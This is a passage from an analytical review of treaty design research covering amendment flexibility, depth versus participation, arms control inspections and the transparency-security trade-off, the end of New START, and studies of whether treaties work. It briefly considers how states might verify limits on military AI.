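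Treaties from the 1990s had less flexible amendment rules than those from the 1970s. Boockmann and Thurner do not explain the change. They did not measure uncertainty or any other cooperation problem, so their figures describe the treaties but do not test the conjectures. The 400 texts are also not independent, because three-quarters are additions that often take their amendment rules from a parent treaty.

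Marcoux (2009), in *Institutional Flexibility in the Design of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, argues that negotiators choose different kinds of flexibility for different problems. This is more precise than F1, which predicts only the amount of flexibility.

Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock (2021), in *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry*, identify uncertainty that a treaty itself creates. Many environmental agreements set up a conference of the parties, a regular meeting where members can develop the rules. Weaker countries may fear that powerful ones will dominate it, and powerful ones cannot easily promise not to. Among 2,090 environmental agreements, escape and withdrawal clauses were more common in those that had both such a conference and very unequal power among members.

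This result makes it harder to treat power and rational design as rival explanations. Unequal power is one of the problems negotiators are trying to solve here, and the right to leave reassures the weaker side. A researcher who leaves out power may therefore attribute exit clauses to other kinds of uncertainty when they exist to provide this reassurance.

### Do demanding treaties drive countries away?

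Many scholars believe that states must choose between depth and participation, because a treaty that requires real changes will attract few members. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom cite a plan to protect the Mediterranean that won general agreement by abandoning any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this on 211 environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join. They counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006 and estimated how each provision affected that number, controlling for the treaty's age, subject and other provisions.

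| Feature of the treaty | Change in number of ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Specific targets discouraged countries from joining, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Assistance for developing countries had by far the largest effect. By these estimates, a treaty with both specific targets and assistance would attract about five times as many ratifications as a treaty with neither (0.70 × 7.48 ≈ 5.2). The main results held when Bernauer and colleagues left out protocols and when they examined rich, poor, large, small, democratic and autocratic countries separately. Assistance mattered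 most to the poorest countries.

The estimated size of the effect is unreliable because governments tend to offer assistance in treaties that need worldwide membership, and these would attract many countries anyway. Bernauer and colleagues say they could not fully correct for this. The model's predictions for individual treaties are also rough. For five of the nine well-known treaties the paper discusses, the actual number of ratifications differs from the prediction by more than 40 percent. Kyoto, for instance, had 109 ratifications, while the model predicted 64.

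The finding on monitoring and enforcement also offers limited reassurance, because the coders recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions, and Bernauer and colleagues concede that many may exist only on paper. Countries have no reason to avoid an enforcement clause they expect nobody to use. Negotiators may also have removed the stricter clauses before the text was final, so Bernauer and colleagues think they have probably underestimated how much specific targets, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter countries.

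Another drawback of counting ratifications is that most of the countries that had ratified Kyoto by 2006 had no target under it. Even a specific target may require no cuts. Russia's emissions, for example, had already fallen below its target because of its economic decline. A treaty can therefore have numerical targets and wide participation but still require little change from most of its members.

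These differences in members' obligations may make wide participation possible. Gilligan (2004) showed in a formal model that depth and participation conflict only if all members must set their policies at the same level. Suppose three countries are willing to cut emissions by 30, 20 and 5 million tonnes. If all must make the same cut, a treaty that includes all three can require only 5 million each, or 15 million in total. Without the third country, the other two could cut 20 million each, or 40 million in total. If each country can make a different cut, all three can join and cut 55 million in total.

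Kyoto and Paris both let countries make different cuts, which Castro (2014) treats as another form of flexibility. But the example assumes that each country's willingness to cut is known and that each would do as much as it could. When governments set their own targets, a country willing to cut 30 million tonnes can promise 10 million and leave the rest to others. It can also promise what it was going to do anyway. The assistance in the ozone treaties came with a fixed timetable for phasing out each chemical, which left countries much less room to promise too little.

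## Inspections in arms control

Arms control is a harder test of the conjectures about monitoring than environmental treaties are, because the same government may want to inspect its rival and have good reasons to keep the rival's inspectors out. An inspector in a missile factory might learn a great deal that could hurt the inspected country in a war, while a foreign expert who reviews a country's emissions figures learns little of that kind.

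Koremenos's corrected version of C1 predicts outside monitors mainly where behaviour is hidden and cheating is also tempting. Disarmament usually involves both problems. *(Re)discovering the continent* reports that 63 percent of the disarmament agreements in the 234-treaty sample give an intergovernmental organisation a role in monitoring.

This fits the prediction, but two groups of cases complicate it. The first is treaties that have inspectors but no central inspectorate, including some of the most important in arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) and later treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow sent their own officials to inspect each other's bases. The second is agreements that governments never reached.

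### Why a country with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Rivals who build weapons against each other often end up no safer and much poorer. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. They set out to explain why states so often refuse inspections.

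Their answer is a trade-off between transparency and security. Access that reveals cheating also reveals things an enemy can exploit, such as where a country keeps its permitted weapons or how poorly it guards them.

In their model, two states bargain period after period over how to divide something both want. One could build new weapons. The other could respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. Under a deal, the first state agrees not to arm and the second offers it better terms in return. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. Let *G* be how much better off the first state would be with the weapons than under punishment, and let *S* be the total amount the deal saves the two sides. With δ as the discount factor, a deal without inspections can hold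 if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the most the rival can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that it finds out about the cheating and withdraws the offer. The rival finds out if it detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, because the model treats success as public knowledge.

Suppose δ is 0.9, λ and *k* are both 0.1, *G* is 3 and *S* is 0.5. The rival then has to detect at least 31 percent of unfinished attempts. If the weapons were more valuable, with a *G* of 4, it would have to detect 53 percent.

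Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites can meet it, the two states can make a "closed" deal, which needs no inspections. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, which includes inspections. An open deal must also limit access, because beyond some level the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this maximum the security requirement.

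Suppose the minimum detection rate is 31 percent and satellites alone achieve 10 percent. If access becomes dangerous only when it raises detection above 60 percent, the states can agree on inspections that bring detection to between 31 and 60 percent. If access becomes dangerous at 20 percent, no level of inspection will work, even though both states would be better off with an agreement.

The model also implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors could learn nothing except whether a state was complying. With good enough monitoring, a state whose rival cheated would be in the same military position as if there had been no deal, and both would have saved money until the cheating began. A severe enforcement problem therefore prevents agreement only when inspectors would also expose valuable secrets. The 2001 list of cooperation problems does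 not include the harm that monitoring itself can do.

### The treaties that are missing from the samples

The model predicts that states will sign treaties without inspections when the need for inspections is low, and will either accept inspectors or sign no treaty when the need is high. It therefore predicts no simple relationship between the need for inspections and their presence in treaties.

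Suppose 100 pairs of rivals would benefit from limiting some weapon. For 30 pairs, satellites can detect cheating, and the rivals sign treaties without inspections. For the other 70, only inspectors could detect it. The trade-off is mild for 20 of these pairs, which sign treaties with inspections, and severe for 50, which sign nothing. A researcher who studies the 50 treaties will find inspectors in every case that needed them and in no others. This fits the corrected C1 perfectly, but the sample leaves out 50 of the 70 pairs that needed inspectors, because they never reached an agreement.

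The negotiations between the world wars followed this pattern. The great powers limited battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Aircraft were different because a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. France insisted on inspections for any limits on air and land forces, and Britain refused. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. British ministers worried about what both Germany and France would learn, because if France knew how weak Britain was, it might stop believing Britain's promise to protect it. The powers did not agree on any limits on aircraft or armies.

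Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors throughout the 1990s, although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed access to that office and to the presidential palaces to be sure that the programmes had ended. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it still had weapons.

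Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. Their evidence can't establish this, because the American government also had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. But the case shows that a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating.

Iraq also bears on centralization, because the inspectors there worked for a neutral agency. In principle, such an agency could avoid the trade-off by looking at everything and reporting only whether a state was complying. This is a better argument for a central monitor than the 2001 article's, which was about establishing the facts, but it depends on both sides trusting the agency to report violations and keep everything else secret.

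The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off may not have caused every failure in them. Coe and Vaynman also document that during the Cold War the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted on its own territory, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. A researcher who took those proposals at face value would overestimate how much inspection the United States wanted.

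Evidence on membership has the same gap. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, reports that tougher inspections do not reduce the number of countries in arms control agreements. Bernauer and colleagues found much the same for monitoring in environmental treaties. But countries that cannot tolerate inspections may keep them out of the text or prevent the treaty altogether, and neither would show up as low membership.

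### A sensor at the factory gate

The INF Treaty is the best evidence for the trade-off, because the weapons and the countries stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. Satellites could not reliably count the missiles because their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but the Soviet Union refused.

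American officials then began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology and radar. They nicknamed the plan "Fruit Loops" because it would have let inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The first stages of the two missiles were identical. Opening every container would have exposed the design of the SS-25, so American engineers developed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate. The sensor measured the second stage through the closed container and could identify an SS-20 while revealing little else. The final treaty provided for continuous monitoring of one factory on each side and short-notice inspections at other listed sites.

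Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. In a 1986 debate about inspecting conventional forces, the head of the General Staff warned that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him, having concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals more than weaken the country.

This last change is harder to interpret because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and wanted better relations with the West. A government that wants a deal may judge its risks more leniently. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can itself make arms control possible. The sensor made inspections safer, but we cannot tell whether the previous Soviet leadership would have accepted it.

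### Twenty-four weapon technologies

Almost every weapon shares some technology with civilian products. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two features of this overlap to predict when arms control will be possible. The first is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the two are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspections. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

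Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some changed category as they developed, which gives 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology before 1970 | Agreements, with a wide choice of ways to monitor |
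| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; long-range rockets before 1970 | Agreements on three, through intrusive inspections or narrow bans; none on the other three |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, monitored by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; space technology since 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, without verification |

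Vaynman and Volpe call the last category the "dead zone". The third category is the most useful for rational design theory because in these cases states adapted inspections to protect their secrets. For example, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go, and inspections under the INF Treaty ended after a set period. Conjecture C1 predicts how much centralization states will choose, but these negotiators mostly bargained over limits on inspectors' access.

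The study includes technologies on which no agreement exists, so it avoids the main weakness of treaty samples, but it has other weaknesses. Only two episodes fall into the most favourable category. The same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes, and a technology that nobody has managed to limit may look harder to monitor in hindsight. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it lacks verification, which they consider a flaw. But if every unverified treaty in the dead zone counts as support, only a well-verified one could count against the theory.

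### Why missile limits failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles and some other weapons. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space launch sites. But according to a 1962 American intelligence estimate, the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same rockets and launch facilities. The United States therefore asked to inspect both military and civilian sites. The Soviet Union rejected this and the talks failed.

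By the early 1970s, military and civilian rockets looked different. Missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known sites with a lot of equipment. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and in May 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, the five-year agreement on offensive missiles.

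Coe and Vaynman attribute the same change to better satellites. They point out that SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could see, while the freeze would have limited the missiles themselves. If monitoring determines what a treaty limits, as it seems to have done here, researchers should not follow the conjectures in treating a treaty's subject as fixed before its monitoring provisions.

The two explanations, both co-authored by Vaynman, are compatible because satellite verification depends both on how sharp the pictures are and on whether the objects in them look different. A third explanation is the balance of forces. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind, but by 1972 it had largely caught up.

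Talks on anti-satellite weapons help distinguish between the first two explanations. They failed three times between 1978 and 1989, when American and Soviet satellites were better than ever. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In June 1979, while one round of these talks was going badly, the same two governments signed SALT II, another agreement on missiles. Better surveillance was evidently not enough when peaceful and military equipment looked alike. Space technology had also become more widely used by then, so the failure cannot be attributed to this resemblance alone.

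### Microprocessors and AI

Vaynman and Volpe's list excludes any technology that cannot be a weapon or a weapon platform on its own. This rules out components such as microprocessors, technologies that only improve other weapons, support equipment such as railways, and means of production. The appendix nevertheless rates some excluded technologies as examples, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. It rates both as hard to distinguish and widely used, which would put them in the dead zone.

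Including them would have made the theory look more successful, since no arms control treaty limits either. Vaynman and Volpe left them out because governments had little to gain from limiting them, so the absence of a treaty doesn't show whether monitoring would have worked. The same reasoning applies to using the study to predict how an agreement on computer chips would fare, because the study contains no attempts to limit chips, successful or failed.

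Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about inspecting AI. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any difference hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings, and governments would refuse because they will use the same technology throughout their armed forces and economies. Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreeing on how states may use AI instead of on what they may possess, but other countries could then respond to a violation only after it has done its damage.

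This forecast is an extrapolation, because AI is not among the 24 technologies and Vaynman and Volpe describe it as an enabling technology, a type that their own rules exclude. The forecast also concerns access to AI systems and their code, which is a different task from monitoring the data centres that train them. The reasoning about secrets is still plausible, and arms control had a poor record in the five dead-zone episodes.

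Coe and Vaynman mention another solution, which their model does not cover. Between the wars, governments could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would then not have needed to tell a lorry from an army truck, and spies could have spotted violations easily, but the economy would have had to run without motor vehicles. States can make a military limit easier to verify by also restricting civilian use, though only if they are willing to give up the civilian benefits.

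### Legally binding agreements

Governments can also try to make a promise credible through its legal form. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (2018), by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, describes a dilemma much like the one over inspections. Fear of cheating gives states a reason to prefer nuclear weapons agreements that are highly legalised, meaning that they are binding and precise and delegate a lot to others. But such agreements also carry a greater risk of constraining the states that sign them.

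Kreps's dataset covers arms control agreements proposed since 1945, whether or not they took effect. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, counts 48 agreements in it, of which 29 (60 percent) entered into force. A study limited to treaties in force would have left out the other 19. The dataset may still omit talks that broke down before anyone had drafted an agreement.

Budlong reports that Kreps found agreements were more likely to become binding if they built on an earlier one. This resembles Copelovitch and Putnam's finding that uncertainty predicts time limits only between states that already have treaties with each other. A first agreement may help by creating habits and monitoring arrangements that the next one can use. But some subjects are easier to agree on, and those would produce a long series of binding agreements even if the early ones did not help the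 later ones.

### Nuclear safeguards and the Biological Weapons Convention

Nuclear and biological weapons programs are hard to detect for similar reasons. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a laboratory that studies a disease to make a vaccine can also study it for use as a weapon. The corrected C1 predicts outside monitors in both cases, but only the nuclear treaty has them.

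Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons may produce nuclear material for peaceful purposes, but they must accept safeguards, a system of checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors examine facilities and records to confirm that no material has gone missing. They can also use remote monitoring and take environmental samples.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that countries accepted this because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from other technology. An inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but raised no concern about military secrets beyond the nuclear programme. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

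The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Even after the programme came to light, the United States did not press for routine inspections of Russian laboratories. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the main reason was to protect American biodefence work. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement that members had spent years negotiating, arguing that the plan would endanger security and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

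The trade-off explains this contrast well, since biotechnology is part of medicine, farming and industry, and inspectors would see a great deal of it. But there are at least two other explanations. One is that the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, so in 1972 it may have thought other countries would have little reason to cheat. The other is power, since the superpowers may have been readier to support inspections that exposed other countries' secrets than their own. They were exempt from compulsory inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty but would have been subject to any under the Biological Weapons Convention.

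Safeguards do not remove the trade-off completely. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives suitable for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that access to the bases could have given the United States a list of targets, so Iran would probably have refused it.

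In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that the IAEA had been inspecting. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency the following month and accused it of helping the attackers, which the agency denied. Israel and the United States had their own intelligence on the sites, so the inspections may have made no difference to the attack. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors is likely to remember that inspected sites were among the targets.

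### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host could cover them to hide their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before suspending them in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

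The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. In 2021 the Biden administration agreed to the full five years without conditions. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on Russia negotiating about weapons the treaty did not cover. Under F2, an end date is valuable partly because it allows this kind of bargaining. The administration instead chose to keep the limits certain for longer.

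Inspections never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, which has a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. Russia said it would still observe the numerical limits. President Putin complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. He may have been looking for a pretext, but the complaint illustrates the security requirement, since access that Russia had tolerated in peacetime looked more dangerous once its bases were under attack.

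The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called instead for a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

Restraint of this kind resembles a closed deal, but it has no signed text, so it would never appear in a sample of treaties. Each side can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Satellites cannot show how many warheads each missile carries, which inspectors used to check. Both countries have missiles that could carry more warheads than they did under the treaty.

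## Whether treaties designed as predicted work better

The United States and Russia both kept within New START's limits while inspectors were visiting their bases. That does not prove that the inspections worked, because both governments may have intended to comply anyway. To show that a provision changes behaviour, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They have done this for some narrower outcomes, such as how many countries join a treaty or what tariffs its members charge. There is much less research on whether inspectors, penalties or courts help a treaty achieve its aims.

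### A review of 224 studies

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties work, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. Only about 82 gave enough detail to pool their results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier puts the number of treaties at 53, all of which have more than two members.

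The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To combine the results, the team converted each one to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how imprecise the estimate is). Chance alone would seldom produce a Z-statistic above about 2.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour, but almost every country has ratified it, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic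 rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

The Z-statistic may exaggerate the lead of trade treaties, because it depends on the precision of an estimate as well as the size of the effect. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.5, and another cuts pollution by 20 percent, with a standard error of 10. The trade treaty scores 4 and the pollution treaty scores 2, although the pollution treaty's estimated effect is ten times as large. Trade researchers often have decades of records on thousands of country pairs, which makes their estimates more precise. But precision alone would not produce a consistent benefit where none existed, so the direction of the trade result is more reliable than the size of the gap.

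Trade treaties may also deal with an easier problem. A country can answer a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, whether or not the treaty mentions punishment. This would explain why, according to Poirier, trade and finance treaties worked equally well with and without formal enforcement. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* similarly calls environmental problems "benign" when countries want the same thing and more "malign" the further their interests diverge. Some researchers class ozone as benign for the European Community, while others class salt in shared rivers as malign.

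### Enforcement, monitoring and the size of the group

For the five subjects other than trade and finance, the review compared treaties with and without four kinds of provision: procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency, and enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only the enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already included a comparison of enforcement mechanisms, so the team did not simply search the results for something that worked.

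If these findings are right, negotiators gain little by adding monitoring without penalties. But failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties may have shown no benefit because nobody has studied them rigorously enough, and they call for more and better research. Yet they also advise governments that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. That claim is too strong to rest on 82 studies of uneven quality.

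The review also found larger effects for treaties negotiated in smaller groups. Poirier suggests that small groups may be more like-minded or feel more accountable. This finding would support M1, the conjecture about restrictive membership, which failed all three of its tests in 2001. However, large UN forums produce most of the human rights treaties and smaller economic organisations produce many of the trade treaties, so the effect of group size is hard to separate from the effect of subject.

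Effects were largest when studies measured them from signature. Hoffman says they were much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force. The team concludes that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already begun to change their behaviour, in which case the studies wrongly attribute that change to the treaty.

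### How useful inspections can look harmful

Comparing treaties with and without a provision can mislead, even in an otherwise perfect study, because negotiators may put the strongest provisions where cheating is most tempting, as rational design theory predicts.

Suppose 100 treaties address easy problems and 100 address hard ones. Negotiators include inspections in 20 of the treaties on easy problems and 80 of those on hard ones.

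| Treaties whose members comply | With inspections | Without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard problems | 48 of 80 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All treaties | 67 of 100 (67%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Inspections raise compliance by 5 percentage points for easy problems and double it for hard ones. Treaties with inspections still have a compliance rate 11 points lower than treaties without them, because most treaties with inspections address hard problems. If each group were split evenly between easy and hard problems, compliance would be 77.5 percent with inspections and 60 percent without.

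Inspections also uncover violations that would otherwise stay secret, so a treaty can appear to work worse when it is working better. If governments commit 40 violations without inspections and outsiders discover a quarter of them, 10 are recorded. If inspections halve the violations to 20 but reveal three quarters of them, 15 are recorded.

Comparing treaties that address equally hard problems would correct the first distortion. The 2022 review partly does this by separating trade and finance from other subjects, but a category such as security still ranges from foreign aid to nuclear disarmament. The review could therefore have missed a real benefit from oversight and transparency when it found none.

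The finding on enforcement could be wrong in either direction. Koremenos found that punishment clauses are more common where the incentive to cheat is strong, which would make enforcement look less effective than it is. But governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

A similar argument concerns which countries join. Jana von Stein argued that research on an International Monetary Fund rule had confused the effect of accepting the rule with differences between the countries that accepted it and those that did not. On this view, the rule screened countries more than it constrained them. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agree that this bias is a real problem but reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Evidence of screening does not rule out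 a further effect on the countries that join, although it makes that effect harder to measure.

### Good compliance with modest promises

By the early 1990s, several scholars had observed that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two leading members of this "managerial" school, attributed most violations to unclear rules, limited capacity and unforeseen change. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency.

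Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states may comply because they promised so little. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. Judging a treaty therefore also means looking at its depth, or how much it requires of states.

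A treaty with poor compliance can achieve more than one with perfect compliance. If a treaty requires a 30 percent cut in pollution and countries cut only 15 percent, they have still achieved more than seven times as much as they would by fully complying with a treaty that requires 2 percent.

Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge 100 percent tariffs without a treaty. As the agreed cuts deepen, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs, but the general link between deeper cuts and longer punishment follows from the repeated game described earlier.

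Their evidence comes from prominent treaties with few enforcement provisions. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels and allowed more missiles on submarines. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. The same pattern would be expected if the large effects at signature in the 2022 review partly reflect changes already under way. The protocol later required much deeper cuts, but it backed them with a trade ban, so its eventual success does not contradict the argument.

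Treaties that became deeper also tended to gain stronger enforcement. The WTO opened markets further than the GATT had and removed a losing country's power to block a ruling. This fits conjectures C4 and S3, which link enforcement problems to central bodies and to penalties.

The arms control treaties of the late Cold War fit the prediction less well. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 cut warheads by about 40 percent, yet neither provided for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. This argument is more persuasive for START than for the INF Treaty, which the superpowers signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

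They could also argue that each side could punish the other by rearming, since they count retaliation by individual states as enforcement. But then almost any treaty between two rivals would have enforcement, and it would be hard to find a case that contradicts their claim.

### Violations at sea

Detecting a violation does little good if nobody responds. Downs and colleagues call the Washington naval treaty of 1922 the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and also the most violated. It limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers weighed closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules more systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about.

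Oil pollution from tankers is a more useful comparison because the treaty design changed while the polluters stayed much the same. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged three to thirty times as much oil as the treaty limits allowed. Governments then required tankers to have the separate ballast tanks mentioned earlier. Compliance was almost perfect, according to research by Ronald Mitchell that Downs and colleagues cite, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

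An inspector in port can easily see whether a ship has the right tanks, but a discharge at sea may have no witnesses. The managerial school attributed the improvement to this transparency. Downs and colleagues point out that the new rules also let governments bar or detain ships without the right certificate, and a day's detention could cost the owner about $20,000, far more than the usual fines. Because both changes came together, we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

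It does suggest why the 2022 review might find little benefit from transparency by itself. In the earlier calculation about monitoring, deterrence equals the chance of detection multiplied by the loss that follows. A study that examines monitoring and enforcement separately can miss a benefit that appears only when a treaty has both.

### Nineteen agreements on conventional forces

The arms control evidence comes from much smaller samples. In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) examined 19 agreements or groups of agreements since 1918 that limited troops, fortifications or weapons such as tanks and warships. Lippert gave each up to one point for each of nine kinds of delegation, including independent staff, monitoring, inspections and the power to enforce, and expected agreements that delegated more to succeed more often.

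Delegation was a poor predictor of success, explaining 12 percent of the variation (r² = 0.12), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Lippert mistakenly gives 0.12 as the correlation in the conclusion. Even a correlation of 0.35 is weak evidence with 19 cases, since one at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven if there were no relationship.

Two of the nine components are worth examining separately. The counts below come from Lippert's scores.

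| Feature | Agreements | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside country signed or helped carry it out | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| No outside country | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Central body carried out inspections | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| No central inspections | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The agreements with central inspections did somewhat better, but the difference is small given how few cases there are. The INF Treaty counts as having no central inspections because the two countries' own officials did the inspecting.

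The result for outside countries is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lippert suggests that a government that breaks its word to a rival may have little left to lose in that relationship, but still cares about offending a third country. Without the outside-country component, the delegation score's correlation with success falls from 0.35 to 0.25.

But outside countries may have been more willing to sign the easier agreements. Four of the eight successes were agreements on the Svalbard archipelago (one), the Åland Islands (one) and the Turkish Straits (two). Lippert notes that the agreements on the two island groups were meant to keep an area demilitarised rather than balance rivals' forces. The only failure with outside involvement, the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, had one of the highest delegation scores. The 2008 agreement between Russia and Georgia had the same score and similar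 arrangements but counts as a success.

Lippert scored success alone, mainly by how long an agreement lasted and whether its members went to war over the issue it addressed. An agreement can score well on these criteria even if a member doesn't comply with it. For example, Georgia and the European Union maintain that Russia never withdrew its troops to their pre-war positions, as the 2008 agreement required, but Russia and Georgia have not fought another war.

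The sample provides very little evidence about penalties. Only three of the bodies could enforce an agreement, and in each case a victorious coalition had imposed it on a defeated country. Governments negotiating as equals would be unlikely to accept the same terms.

### How long arms control agreements last

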